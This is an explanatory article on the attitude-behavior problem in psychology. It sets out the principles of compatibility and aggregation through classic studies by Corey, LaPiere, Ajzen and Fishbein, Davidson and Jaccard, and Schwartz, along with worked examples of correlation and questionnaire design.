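# The principle of compatibility and the aggregation of behavioral measures

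## What problem were the two rules meant to solve?

The principle of compatibility and the principle of aggregation are measurement rules from social and personality psychology that bear on how well one can predict what people do from what they say about themselves. The principle of compatibility is that an attitude predicts a behavior well when the two measures concern the same thing at the same level of generality. The principle of aggregation is that a total over many behaviors is more reliable and representative than any single behavior in it. Psychologists came to these rules after several decades in which careful questionnaires had often predicted behavior badly.

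### Corey's study of cheating

In 1937 the educational psychologist Stephen Corey compared university students' attitudes toward cheating with how much they cheated. In psychology, an attitude is a person's favorable or unfavorable evaluation of something. The textbook chapter *Attitudes, Behavior, and Persuasion* gives people, products and social groups as examples of things a person might evaluate. A person can also evaluate an action, such as cheating on an examination.

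Nobody can observe an evaluation directly, so researchers infer it from self-reports, meaning what people say about their own attitudes, traits or behavior. The usual instrument is an attitude scale, a set of statements about one topic with graded answers. Corey's scale had fifty statements about cheating on examinations. *The Relationship between Overt Verbal Attitude Responses toward Cheating Behavior, Achievement Needs* (Mulcahy, 1967) reports that students could agree, strongly agree, disagree, strongly disagree or mark "undecided" for each statement, and that they did not sign the questionnaire. Researchers typically score such a scale by turning each answer into a number from 1 to 5, reversing the numbers for statements worded in the opposite direction, and adding them up. With fifty statements, totals can range from 50 to 250. Misreading one statement changes a student's total by at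 most four points, which is the main reason for having so many.

Corey also needed a score for the behavior. His students took five objective tests at one-week intervals and graded their own papers. He measured cheating by how much a student changed the paper while grading it.

The correlation between attitude and cheating was .02, so a student's answers to fifty statements about cheating gave Corey practically no help in predicting how much that student would cheat. *From Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003) reports this figure and describes the attitude measure as highly reliable, which makes a poor questionnaire an unlikely explanation.

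### What a correlation means in practice

A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together across people. To compute it, one restates each person's two scores as distances above or below the group average, in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores), then multiplies each person's two distances and averages the products. If people who are above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other, the products are mostly positive and r is positive. If there is no pattern, the positive and negative products cancel and r is near zero.

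A correlation is hard to interpret from the number alone. Squaring it gives the share of the variance (the differences between people) on one measure that goes along with differences on the other. One can also split people at the midpoint of each measure and count the people in each resulting group. The figures in the last two columns below are calculated as if both sets of scores followed a bell curve. Cheating scores may well not, so these figures are only a guide.

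| Correlation | Shared variance | Of 100 people in the upper half on attitude, number in the upper half on behavior | Reduction in typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| .02 | under 0.1% | 51 | about 0% |
| .10 | 1% | 53 | 0.5% |
| .30 | 9% | 60 | 5% |
| .60 | 36% | 70 | 20% |

Chance alone would put 50 of the 100 people in the upper half. A correlation of .10 is therefore almost impossible to notice in individual cases, though it can matter across a large population. A patient observer might notice the tendency at .30. Psychologists regard .60 as a strong result for predicting behavior, but even then about 30 of every 100 people are in the half opposite the one predicted.

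A correlation does not by itself establish a cause. *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* (Frymier and Nadler, 2017) gives the example of malaria, which people once blamed on swamp air because those who lived near swamps caught it more often. Malaria is caused by a parasite, and the mosquitoes that carry it also live near swamps.

### Reliability, on both sides

Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that would recur if the measurement were repeated in an equivalent form. Researchers often estimate it by giving the same people two versions of a test and correlating the results. The correlation is itself the estimate and does not need to be squared. A reliability of .90 means that about nine tenths of the variance between people would recur and one tenth is noise. Noise cannot be predicted, so an unreliable measure will correlate weakly with everything, even things it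 is truly related to.

A measure can be unreliable even when it is scored accurately, because a person's responses can vary from one set of items to the next. Mulcahy reviews the research on a test of the need for achievement, in which people write stories about pictures and a trained reader scores the stories for themes of striving and success. When readers scored the same stories twice, a month apart, the two sets of scores correlated at .95. Yet in a 1950 study by Lowell, two versions of the test with three pictures each correlated at only .22, partly because a few people's scores shifted a great deal. With all six pictures in one sitting, the correlation was .64.

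The same holds for behavior. A researcher can record without error whether a pupil cheated on Tuesday, but that record may still poorly predict whether the pupil will cheat on Wednesday. Mulcahy cites a study by Gross (1946) of seventh graders over five days, in which two thirds of the children who cheated did so only once. An observer who came on one of those days, chosen at random, would have had a four in five chance of missing any given one-time cheater and recording that child as honest. A better attitude questionnaire could not correct that error.

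### How common the failure was

Later work on cheating gave mixed results. At the University of Maryland, Mulcahy ran a study much like Corey's, with a 35-item attitude measure. Some weeks after filling it in, students heard a taped statistics lecture, took a 30-item test on it and corrected their own papers, unaware that the researcher had copied their original answers. Mulcahy compared 33 students who altered their papers with 33 from the same classes who did not, and found no difference in attitude. The two groups did differ in how many errors they had made on the test, which suggests that the immediate situation influenced whether students cheated.

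By contrast, *Classroom Cheating* (1971), a study of 193 undergraduates who each had three chances to cheat while scoring tests, concluded that attitudes, perceptions and behavior were largely consistent. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. By the usual standard, a correlation must reach roughly .24 to be statistically significant with 66 students, but only about .14 with 193. A weak but real link could easily be significant in the larger study and not in the smaller one.

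Reviewers also found a weak link between attitudes and behavior when they looked beyond cheating. In 1935 the psychologist Gordon Allport had called attitude probably the most indispensable concept in American social psychology, because no other term appeared more often in the literature and because attitudes served so many functions. Armitage and Christian note that psychologists had also long assumed that attitudes predict what people do. Wicker (1969), in *Attitudes versus Actions*, tested that assumption against 42 studies, on subjects that included ethnic groups, jobs and breastfeeding. The typical correlation was about .15 and few exceeded .30, although Frymier and Nadler note that some were as high as .60. Wicker concluded that attitudes were more likely to have little or no relation to behavior than a close one, and some psychologists began to doubt whether the concept was worth keeping.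 Critics thought this too gloomy and pointed out that Wicker had relied mostly on laboratory experiments, whereas surveys of voters found that attitudes toward candidates were closely related to votes. Schuman and Johnson (1976), in *Attitudes and behavior*, covered a broader set of studies and judged that most showed a positive relation that could not be dismissed, though it was too small for attitude questions to replace observing behavior.

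Personality researchers had run into the same puzzle with traits. A trait, such as honesty or persistence, is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Unlike an attitude, it need not involve an evaluation of anything. A persistent person persists at tasks they dislike as well as tasks they like. If honesty is a trait, a child who is honest in one setting should usually be honest in another. But Hartshorne and May, in a very large study of schoolchildren published between 1928 and 1930, found that conduct in one setting was a poor guide to conduct elsewhere. They concluded that deception, cooperation and persistence were groups of specific habits rather than general traits. The children's answers to questions about right and wrong were little help either, since those who had cheated gave the same kinds of answers, in about the same proportions, as those who had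 not.

### The asymmetry and the two rules

Some psychologists explained these results by features of the person, such as how strongly someone held an attitude. Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, two American social psychologists, looked instead at how researchers had set up the comparison. As Armitage and Christian recount, they observed in 1975 that studies often used a very global attitude, such as the attitude to religion, to predict a very specific action, such as attending church. The studies also measured attitudes with dozens of items, so that no single answer counted for much, but often measured behavior by a single act observed once. Many researchers had in effect accepted a one-item measure of religious behavior, though few would have trusted a one-item questionnaire to measure religious feeling. A single act can be misleading, since a religious person may miss church one Sunday because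 of a cold, and an unbeliever may go to please a grandmother.

There are two ways to put the comparison right, and they correspond to the two rules.

The first rule, the principle of compatibility, is to measure people's attitude toward the specific behavior being predicted. Anyone who wants to predict whether people will attend church this Sunday should ask how they feel about doing that, not how they feel about religion in general. Fishbein and Ajzen, who at first called the principle "correspondence", described both attitudes and behaviors by four elements (action, target, context and time). Reviewing the research in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) found strong relations only where the two measures agreed closely on at least the target and the action.

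Mulcahy had come near the same idea ten years earlier, in a criticism of another cheating study. Freeman and Ataöv (1960) had asked students whether they had ever cheated in an exam, and found no significant correlation between their answers and cheating in one particular exam. Mulcahy objected that the question was not about that exam. A student could truthfully admit to having cheated before and still be honest in that exam. The answers also varied little, with 38 students saying yes and only 5 saying no, which made a correlation harder to detect.

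The second remedy keeps the general question and changes what the researcher observes. Frymier and Nadler give the example of José, who cares about the environment. He might recycle, drive a hybrid car, install solar panels, eat locally grown food or walk to work. It is very hard to predict which of these he will do, because each depends on circumstances unrelated to his attitude. For instance, he may rent his home and have no roof to put panels on. But he should do more of these things overall than someone who does not care, and a score that adds them up should show the difference. Psychologists call such a score a behavioral index, and the principle of aggregation is the general reason to expect it to work better than a single act.

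Compatibility concerns what the two measures are about, while aggregation concerns how many observations go into them. A researcher can follow either rule while neglecting the other. A single question about a specific act may predict that act fairly well without aggregation. Someone could also record church attendance on fifty Sundays and get a very reliable score for churchgoing, but that score would still be narrow compared with a person's attitude to religion as a whole. Adding up different acts, such as praying, giving to the church and reading scripture, evens out the accidents of particular occasions and also makes the behavior measure about as broad as the attitude, so the two become compatible. Much of the confusion over the two rules comes from this overlap.

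Corey's study shows why it matters to keep them apart. Corey observed each student on five tests, so the criticism of relying on a single observation does not quite apply. But all five tests gave students an opportunity for the same kind of cheating, changing their answers while grading their own work. The attitude scale was already about cheating on examinations, which is much closer to the behavior than an attitude to religion is to attending a Sunday service. To follow the principle of compatibility, Corey would have to ask the students how they felt about changing their own answers on that week's test. Under the principle of aggregation, Corey would keep the fifty statements and also record other sorts of cheating, such as copying from a neighbor or bringing in notes. Corey's correlation of .02 does not show which change would have helped more, or whether either would have been enough.

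## When do an attitude and a behavior match?

To apply the principle of compatibility, a researcher compares the attitude and behavior measures on Ajzen and Fishbein's four elements: action, target, context and time.

### The four elements

The action is what a person does, and the target is the thing, person or group that the action concerns. The context is the setting, and the time is when the action happens. *Constructing Questionnaires Based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Francis, Eccles and colleagues, 2004) applies these four terms to a doctor who refers patients with back pain for a spinal x-ray. The action is the referral, the target is the patient, the context is the back pain, and the time is implicitly the consultation. Someone else might reasonably call the x-ray the target, but the label matters little as long as the attitude question and the record of behavior cover the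 same details.

Each element can be specific or general. Suppose a researcher records whether a woman puts money in a Red Cross collecting tin outside her supermarket at noon on Saturday. All four elements of this single act are specific. If the researcher watches her every Saturday for a year, the time becomes general. Watching her at the train station and at her front door too makes the context general. Counting her gifts to other charities broadens the target, and counting volunteering and blood donation broadens the action. Together, these observations measure her charitable behavior as a whole, and the first Saturday is a very small part of that measure.

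A question can also leave elements open. "How do you feel about the Red Cross?" specifies a target but no action, context or time. It best matches a record of many things a person might do for or against the Red Cross, in many places, over a long period. But people may fill in the open elements differently, with one thinking of disaster relief and another of a pushy donation collector.

How a researcher takes a measurement determines its four elements, whatever the measure is called. A study may report on "environmental behavior" when the researcher only weighed the glass in residents' recycling bins one Tuesday. That measures recycling glass, at home, in one particular week. Similarly, a scale titled "attitude toward exercise" measures an attitude toward gyms if every statement on it is about gyms. Two measures can therefore have the same name and still match poorly.

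### From "correspondence" to "compatibility"

Francis and colleagues credit the principle to Fishbein's work in 1967. In 1977 Ajzen and Fishbein called it correspondence and defined it by how nearly identical the attitude and the behavior were in target, action, context and time. Ajzen renamed it compatibility in his 1988 book *Attitudes, Personality, and Behavior*, where he defined two measures as compatible to the extent that they treat these four elements at the same level of generality. The US National Cancer Institute's guidance on measuring intentions quotes a stricter version from 2005, in which Ajzen and Fishbein wrote that the measures should "involve exactly the same action, target, context, and time." In a 2020 article of frequently asked questions, Ajzen explained that researchers may define a behavior as broadly or narrowly as they like, but must then define everything they use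 to predict it in the same way.

The 1988 wording is too loose on its own, because an attitude and a behavior must match in content as well as in level of generality. A person's attitude toward attending church this Sunday is as specific as the behavior of going to a football match this Sunday, but nobody would expect the attitude to predict the behavior.

Compatibility is also a matter of degree, since two measures can agree on some elements and differ on others. In their review, Ajzen and Fishbein gave the most weight to the target and the action. An attitude toward attending church, with no date specified, matches attendance this Sunday imperfectly, but much more closely than an attitude toward the church does.

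### What the rule predicts

An attitude can be toward a target or an action, and a researcher can record a single act or build a behavioral index. The table shows what the principle predicts for each of the four combinations, with churchgoing as the example.

| | Single act: attending church this Sunday | Behavioral index: attending, giving money, volunteering, defending the church in arguments and so on |
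|---|---|---|
| **Attitude toward a target:** "the church" | Weak relation. Many things besides a person's view of the church affect one Sunday morning. | Strong relation. Both measures cover the church in general. |
| **Attitude toward an action:** "my attending church this Sunday" | Strong relation. All four elements agree, or nearly so. | Weaker relation. Attending this Sunday is only a small part of the index. |

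Some of these relations should be stronger than others, but none should be zero. People who like the church will usually like the idea of attending this Sunday, so either attitude will partly predict either kind of behavior.

The table leaves out a common case, in which a researcher counts how often someone does the same thing. In a count of church attendance over fifty Sundays, for example, the action is specific but the time is general, so the measure is neither a single act nor an index of different behaviors. The best match is an attitude toward attending church regularly, measured with a question that doesn't name a particular Sunday.

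Adding detail to an attitude question can worsen its match with the behavior, although people often mistake the principle for advice to make such questions as specific as possible. For example, asking how people feel about the nine o'clock service this Sunday is a poor way to predict a year of churchgoing, because a regular churchgoer who is traveling this weekend or prefers the eleven o'clock service would give a misleading answer.

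Francis and colleagues say that researchers can study a broad behavior, such as a doctor's x-ray referrals in general, provided every measure in the questionnaire is equally broad. Their example of a mismatch is a questionnaire that asks doctors about their attitude toward prescribing antibiotics in general and their intention to prescribe them for an uncomplicated sore throat. A doctor may think highly of antibiotics and still not prescribe them for a sore throat, which is usually viral. If the answers to the two questions are only weakly related, the researcher cannot tell whether the theory is wrong or the questions were badly matched.

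Sometimes the behavior of interest is broad. Health officials who want people to eat better care about their overall diet, not only whether they eat an apple on Thursday. For a behavior like diet, the National Cancer Institute recommends that the intention questions and the behavior measure both cover several forms of it, such as eating fruit and vegetables, monitoring fat intake and avoiding sweets.

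### LaPiere's hotels and restaurants

The most famous mismatch between words and actions comes from a 1931 car trip, recounted in the comic strip *Attitudes vs. Actions* (Fetter-Vorm, 2017). The Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with two Chinese students, a young married couple. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, so LaPiere expected many hotels and restaurants to turn the couple away, but only one of the 251 they visited did.

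Six months later, LaPiere wrote to the places he and the couple had visited and asked whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. About half (128) replied, and 118 of those (92%) said no. Since only one place had refused the couple, at least 117 of those 118 had already served them.

| Element | LaPiere's letter | The visit |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Accepting someone as a guest | Serving a meal or renting out a room |
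| Target | Any Chinese person at all | One well-dressed young couple who spoke fluent English |
| Context | Not stated | Face to face, often with a white companion present |
| Time | Not stated | One day, about six months before the letter |

The actions match fairly well, unlike in the usual case, where a general attitude is compared with a specific act. The targets differ most, because many respondents had probably met few Chinese travelers and may have pictured a stereotype. The context also differs, since it is much easier to write "no" on a form than to say it to two polite people standing at the desk with their luggage. The four elements also don't cover who responded. The owner may have answered the letter, while a clerk or a waitress may have served the couple.

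LaPiere's letter would have matched the behavior better if it had asked how the desk clerk would feel about renting a room that evening to a well-dressed Chinese couple who spoke good English and had a white friend with them. Alternatively, LaPiere could have kept the general question and observed how each establishment treated many different Chinese guests over a year, including which rooms they got, what they paid and how long they waited for a table.

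The mismatch explains why the answers need not have predicted the behavior, but not why the two differed in this direction, with nearly everyone answering no but saying yes in person. Explaining the direction requires some account of the situation, such as how awkward it is to turn people away to their faces.

LaPiere's results also cannot provide a useful correlation, because a correlation requires both measures to vary and the behavior hardly varied. If the one place that refused the couple was not among the 128 that replied, every place in the comparison behaved the same way and the correlation is undefined. The study shows a large gap between what establishments said and what they did, but not whether the more prejudiced ones were more likely to refuse.

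LaPiere may have meant to criticize questionnaires rather than to show that attitudes fail to predict behavior. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus Actions: LaPiere's (1934) Classic Study Revisited*, argue that psychologists have commonly misread the study. They say LaPiere defined an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way. By that definition, the journey was better evidence of the attitude than the questionnaire was, and the gap was between the real attitude and what a questionnaire measures. The principle of compatibility partly answers his criticism by giving researchers a way to write better questionnaires.

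### How to write a matched question

In *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire*, Ajzen tells researchers to define the behavior by its four elements before they do anything else. His theory of planned behavior holds that people act on their intentions, and that an intention depends on the person's attitude toward the action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. All of these have to match the behavior, so the researcher describes it the same way in every question.

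Suppose a hospital wants to predict which employees will take the bus to work on at least three of the five workdays next week. The table starts with a vague question and adds one detail at a time. Employees answer each question on a scale from "bad" to "good."

| Question | What is new | Someone who could answer "good" and still drive every day |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the environment is... | A general issue | Someone who has given up meat and thinks that is enough |
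| The bus service is... | The target | Someone who wants it for people who cannot drive |
| Taking the bus is... | The action | Someone who is glad when other drivers do it |
| My taking the bus is... | The person | Someone who takes it into town on Saturday nights |
| My taking the bus to work is... | The context | Someone who plans to start in spring |
| My taking the bus to work next week would be... | The time | Someone who likes the idea but is on vacation until Friday and will drive that day |
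| My taking the bus to work on at least three days next week would be... | The amount | Someone whose child gets sick on Monday |

Each detail added to the question removes a reason why an honest answer could fail to predict behavior. Even with a well-matched question, a sick child or a bus strike can prevent the behavior.

The record of behavior has to fit the final question too. Ticket data would work if they showed whether each employee rode to the hospital on at least three days. Checking who gets off the bus on Wednesday would be inadequate because it would miss someone who rode on the other four days.

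Each of the earlier questions would suit a different behavior. A question about "taking the bus to work," with no date, would match a year of commuting records. A question about "the bus service" would match an index that included riding the bus, recommending it to friends and voting for more bus lanes.

In Ajzen's example, the behavior is exercising after surgery for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for three months. The attitude question starts with "My exercising" and repeats that description, and patients rate it on seven-point scales such as bad to good and pleasant to unpleasant. The wording is clumsy, but it makes patients unlikely to answer a different question from the one the researcher had in mind. Ajzen suggests writing five or six questions for each thing the researcher wants to measure, testing them on a small group and dropping any that do not fit with the rest. After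 the three months, the researcher asks the patients whether they exercised that much.

The same example shows that identical wording does not guarantee a match. Patients also report on the questionnaire whether they exercised this much in the past three months. Ajzen warns that their answers may not predict their future exercise well, because the answers describe a time before the operation. The action is the same, but the context has changed from ordinary life to recovery.

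### Cases that are hard to classify

Some of the cases that Ajzen and Fishbein discussed in 1977 do not fit neatly into the scheme. Voting is the most important. Attitudes toward candidates are closely related to votes, as the critics of Wicker's review pointed out, even though the table of predictions suggests that a general attitude toward a candidate should poorly predict a single act on a single day. The relationship is close because a vote does little more than express an evaluation of the candidate. Someone who likes the candidate has few other reasons to consider in the voting booth, so their attitude toward the candidate and their attitude toward voting for that candidate are nearly the same. Signing a petition is similar. Someone who opposes a new airport can sign a petition against it in a few seconds, whereas going to a public hearing may require a free evening and a babysitter.

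This explanation applies to which candidate people choose, not to whether they vote, which also depends on things like the weather and the length of the line. It works better when the researcher asks about every candidate, because a voter who likes one may like another even more. Signing a petition may not express an evaluation either, since a person may sign only to get away from whoever is collecting signatures. Researchers should therefore decide whether an act mainly expresses an evaluation before they look at the results. Otherwise, they can too easily decide that every act a general attitude happens to predict is an expression of an evaluation.

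The target of a behavior can also be unclear. When a neighbor comes to the door collecting for the Heart Fund, an American charity appeal to fight heart disease, the action is giving money, but the target could be the Heart Fund or the neighbor. If the Heart Fund is the target, the neighbor is part of the context. A researcher who asks only about the Heart Fund will miss people who do not care about the charity but want to stay on good terms with the neighbor. The easiest solution is to ask people how they would feel about giving money to a neighbor who came to the door to collect for the Heart Fund, so that the researcher does not have to decide which is the target.

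"Birth control" is ambiguous in another way, because it can mean a product, a public policy or something a person does. Most people who approve of it are probably thinking at least partly about whether it should be available. A woman who is trying to have a child may strongly approve of birth control and, without contradiction, not use it. "My using birth control" specifies both the action and who would do it. This is why Ajzen words the exercise questions around the respondent.

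In the last case, the attitude question and the behavioral measure concern the same action, but the question does not specify an amount. A researcher asks students whether spending time studying is valuable, then records how many hours each one studies. A student who thinks five hours a week is plenty and one who thinks thirty is barely enough can both agree completely, so their identical answers cannot help predict the difference in their hours.

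### Why the answer scale matters

Researchers can deal with quantity by putting an amount in the question, as Ajzen does with "three times per week." This works well if they also record whether each person exercised at least that often. It works less well if they count how many times each person exercised, as exercise researchers usually do.

Rhodes, Matheson and Blanchard (2006) suggest in *Beyond Scale Correspondence* that the usual format may come from the theory's early focus on behaviors like voting, which people either do or do not do. They explain that with exercise, a question about a fixed amount can separate people who would hate to do that much from people who would enjoy it, but not people who would enjoy that amount from people who would enjoy more.

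Suppose five students would like to exercise 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 times a week, and each ends up exercising one time fewer than that. If a researcher asks how many times a week they would like to exercise, the correlation between their answers and their behavior is a perfect 1. If the researcher instead asks them to rate how enjoyable exercising four times a week would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, the first two students might answer 2 and 4, and the other three would all answer 7. The correlation falls to about .88 because the top of the scale hides the differences among those three students, although no one's attitude or behavior has changed.

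Rhodes and colleagues tested both formats on 420 undergraduates. In the fixed format, students read a definition of regular exercise as at least 30 minutes of moderate activity, four or more times per week, and rated it on seven-point scales such as enjoyable to unenjoyable. In the open format, they filled in a blank, as in "Exercising ---- times per week over the next 2 weeks would be enjoyable." One group answered the open questions first and the other the fixed questions first, in case order affected the answers. Two weeks later, the students reported how much they had exercised.

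Answers to the open questions correlated more strongly with both intentions and exercise. Rhodes and colleagues concluded that this was because the open answers varied more, not because the questions asked "how many times?", as the behavior measure did. A matching answer scale may therefore help mainly by giving people enough room to show how they differ, which is a reason to be careful about treating the answer scale as a fifth element alongside the other four.

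The open format also gave more practical results, because students answered in times per week. Rhodes and colleagues could estimate how many weekly sessions students would have to consider worthwhile or enjoyable before they did the recommended four. The estimate was more than four, so a student who sees four sessions as the ideal will probably do fewer.

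## Does matching raise the correlation, and by how much?

If the principle of compatibility is right, studies with well-matched measures of attitude and behavior should have found higher correlations, even in the years when psychologists were starting to doubt that attitudes predict behavior. Ajzen and Fishbein tested this in their 1977 review.

### Sorting the old studies

Ajzen and Fishbein collected 109 investigations reporting a total of 142 relations between an attitude and a behavior. For each relation, they judged whether the two measures shared a target and whether they shared an action. For example, an attitude toward the church and a record of church attendance share only the target. An attitude toward an ethnic group and the treatment of one member of that group share neither, because the attitude is toward the whole group and specifies no action.

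They then sorted the results by strength, counting correlations of at least .40 as strong. They divided the fully matched cases by whether they considered the measures sound or questionable.

| What the attitude and behavior shared | No significant relation | Weak or mixed relation | Strong relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither target nor action | 26 | 1 | 0 | 27 |
| Target or action, not both | 20 | 47 | 4 | 71 |
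| Both, questionable measures | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Both, sound measures | 0 | 0 | 26 | 26 |

A strong relation appeared in 35 of the 44 fully matched cases, 4 of the 71 partly matched cases and none of the 27 unmatched ones. The threshold for a strong relation was a correlation of .40, which is not especially demanding because it means the two measures share only 16% of their variance. Still, most of the correlations in Wicker's review were well below .40.

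A count like this is crude because a correlation of .30 would go in the first results column for a study with 30 participants and in the second for a study with 200. The table also cannot show how much higher the correlations were, only how many passed .40.

A more serious worry is that Ajzen and Fishbein sorted the cases themselves. They had a theory to defend and knew the published results, and some cases, such as the neighbor collecting for the Heart Fund, are hard to classify. They may also have looked harder for faults in studies that had found weak relations. Among the fully matched cases, they put all nine of the weak or mixed results in the row for questionable measures. This could be because poor measures weaken correlations, or because disappointing results made the measures look poor.

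A few generous decisions about which cases counted as fully matched could not have produced this pattern. Even if ten of the strong results in the fully matched group really belonged in the partly matched group, strong relations would still make up 25 of 34 fully matched cases (74%), compared with 14 of 81 partly matched cases (17%). These counts include both sound and questionable measures.

Even if the studies were sorted perfectly, a study of voters and a study of race relations would differ in much more than how well their questions match the behavior, and any of those differences could affect the correlation. A better test keeps the people and the behavior the same and changes only the question.

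### Four questions about the pill

The best-known test of this kind is a survey by Davidson and Jaccard (1979), reported in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*. They interviewed 244 married women in a Midwestern American city three times over two years. One behavior they studied was whether a woman used birth control pills during that time. They measured four attitudes, each matching that behavior more closely than the one before, and Frymier and Nadler list the correlations.

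| Attitude toward... | Element made more specific | Correlation with using the pill | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control | None | .083 | 0.7% |
| Birth control pills | Target | .323 | 10% |
| Using birth control pills | Action | .525 | 28% |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | Time | .572 | 33% |

The first question, about birth control in general, was almost useless for predicting pill use, because a woman who relied on a diaphragm could think very highly of birth control and never take a pill. Asking about pills removes that problem, but a woman might approve of the pill for other people and avoid it herself because it made her ill. Asking about using the pill comes closer to her own decision.

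Most of the improvement came from specifying the target and the action, the two elements that Ajzen and Fishbein had singled out. Specifying the two years added less than .05, which could be due to chance. With 244 women, that difference would reach the usual standard of significance only if the answers to the last two questions correlated with each other at about .90 or more. They may have, since the questions are so similar, but we cannot tell from the four correlations alone.

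Part of the rise may also be due to a lack of variation in answers to the first question, the same problem Rhodes and colleagues found with their fixed exercise questions. If nearly all the women approved of birth control, their answers to that question would hardly have differed. The more specific questions may have correlated more strongly with behavior partly because women disagreed more about them. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare how much the answers to each question varied.

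Even the most specific question left about two thirds of the variance unexplained. Davidson and Jaccard found that attitudes and intentions predicted behavior less well when events outside the woman's control could intervene. The clearest example is the other behavior they studied, having a child, since a couple can want a baby and try for one without conceiving. Prediction was also worse for women whose attitudes changed during the first year. The women's level of education did not affect how well attitudes and intentions predicted behavior.

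An earlier survey of 270 married women in the Midwest, *Population psychology*, had found a similar pattern. It covered having a two-child family, having a child within two years and using the pill. The more the attitude and intention questions differed in specificity, the lower the correlation between the answers. This supports the rule for attitudes and stated intentions, but the survey doesn't show whether the rule also holds for behavior.

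### Voting, games and the Sierra Club

Matching also raises the correlation in areas that have little to do with family planning, though the size of the improvement depends on how poorly the general question predicts the behavior.

Fishbein, Thomas and Jaccard (1976), in *Voting Behaviour in Britain*, compared attitudes toward candidates with attitudes toward voting for them. Attitude toward the candidate correlated .51 with the vote, and attitude toward voting for the candidate correlated .85. The shared variance rose from 26% to 72%.

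The correlation of .51 is already high by the standards of this literature, as one would expect if a vote mostly expresses an evaluation. But a voter can like one candidate and want to vote for another, especially when there are more than two parties. A voter might like the Liberal best, think the Liberal has no chance, and vote Labour to keep the Conservative out. A question about voting for the Liberal lets the voter take this into account. It is also very close to asking how the person will vote, which helps explain why its correlation with the vote is so high.

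In experiments published in 1970, Ajzen and Fishbein had people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. Players' attitude toward choosing the cooperative move was a much better predictor of how often they cooperated than their attitude toward the other player was, since someone can like an opponent and still want to win.

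Weigel, Vernon and Tognacci (1974), in *Specificity of the Attitude as a Determinant of Attitude-Behavior Congruence*, studied help for the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization. They measured several attitudes, from a broad concern for a clean environment to an attitude toward the Sierra Club itself. Later, the same people had a chance to commit to helping the club. Attitudes toward the club correlated with that commitment at .60, while the broadest environmental attitude correlated with it at only .16.

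This result doesn't quite fit a strict version of the rule. "The Sierra Club" names a target but no action, so it should match the behavior only partly, and only 4 of the 71 partly matched cases in the 1977 review produced a strong relation. The attitude may have predicted behavior so well partly because the researchers offered people several levels of commitment rather than one act to accept or refuse. A scale running from no help to a lot of help is closer to a general measure of support for the club, which a general attitude toward the club should predict. Studies that vary the number of behaviors test this idea directly. The result also suggests that matching the target can provide most of the benefit of full matching when few other considerations affect whether people who like an organization help it.

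### What about context?

Ajzen and Fishbein's tallies cover only the target and the action. There is much less evidence for the other two elements, context and time, and their appearing together in the definition doesn't show that all four matter equally.

None of the comparisons above varies only the context. A researcher could do so by asking employees how they feel about recycling paper in general and at work, then checking the bins in the office. The more specific question should predict behavior better only if people feel differently about recycling in different places. An employee who recycles carefully at home, for example, may resent walking to another floor to do it at work. If most people feel the same in both places, the two questions will predict equally well, and matching the context will seem unimportant.

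This applies to the other elements too. A detail in a question is useful to the extent that it separates people who would otherwise give the same answer but behave differently. Adding "in the kitchen" to a question about washing dishes makes it more specific but almost certainly no better at predicting who washes them.

### The time in the question and the time before the behavior

Time is more confusing than context because it enters a study in two ways. A question may name a period, such as "during the next two years," and time also passes between the answer and the behavior. Only the named period is part of compatibility. A question can name the right period and still predict badly because people change their minds before it arrives.

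In Davidson and Jaccard's survey, specifying the time raised the correlation slightly. But attitudes and intentions predicted behavior substantially less well when the interval was two years rather than one.

Schwartz (1978), in *Temporal Instability as a Moderator of the Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, separated the two more cleanly by keeping the question the same and changing only the delay. He gave undergraduates at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem a long questionnaire with a few items about helping others, mixed in with political questions to make those items less memorable. In one item, students rated how strongly they would feel morally obliged to agree if the Institute for the Blind asked them to spend a few afternoons or evenings a week reading with its pupils.

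Some months later, the students received a real letter from the director of the Jewish Institute for the Blind, asking for volunteers to read to its pupils on several afternoons. The letter had no visible connection to the questionnaire. The students replied by postcard, and Schwartz scored their replies from 0 for a refusal to 4 for a commitment to regular visits. About half refused or never answered, and 6% committed to regular visits.

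The item and the letter matched closely in action, target and context, and fairly well in time, since both mentioned afternoons, although neither gave a date. One group of students had answered the questionnaire about six months before the letter, another about three months before, and a third on both occasions. Schwartz also added up seven of the helping items, including the one about blind pupils, to form a general index of how obliged students felt to help others.

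| When students answered | Number of students | Correlation of the specific item with volunteering | Correlation of the general index with volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before, once only | 59 | .13 | .14 |
| Three months before, once only | 51 | .47 | .04 |
| Both times: answers from six months before | 141 | .13 | .10 |
| Both times: answers from three months before | 141 | .26 | .09 |

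The specific item predicted volunteering better after the shorter delay, both between the groups that answered once and within the group that answered twice. Its wording was the same each time, so it was equally compatible with the letter, and compatibility cannot explain the weaker prediction after the longer delay. An obvious possible explanation is that some students' attitudes changed.

Scores on the general index, taken three months apart, correlated at .65. Unreliable measurement could explain part of the shortfall from 1, but the correlation was still clearly below 1 after Schwartz corrected for it, so some students' attitudes had really changed. Answers to the single item correlated at .58. It is harder to tell how much of the change in those answers was noise, because there were no other items on the same subject.

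Schwartz also averaged each student's two answers to the specific item. The average predicted volunteering less well (.21) than the later answer alone (.26). If the earlier answer had been an equally good measure of the same unchanged attitude, averaging should have helped. But this result adds little separate evidence of change, because it follows almost entirely from the figures already given. Correlations of .13 and .26 with the behavior, and .58 with each other, imply a correlation of about .22 for the average.

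The evidence for the effect of delay is only suggestive. Both comparisons were significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, but neither would have been significant on the stricter two-tailed test that most researchers use. The correlation of .47 is also imprecise because it comes from only 51 students, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .2 to .65.

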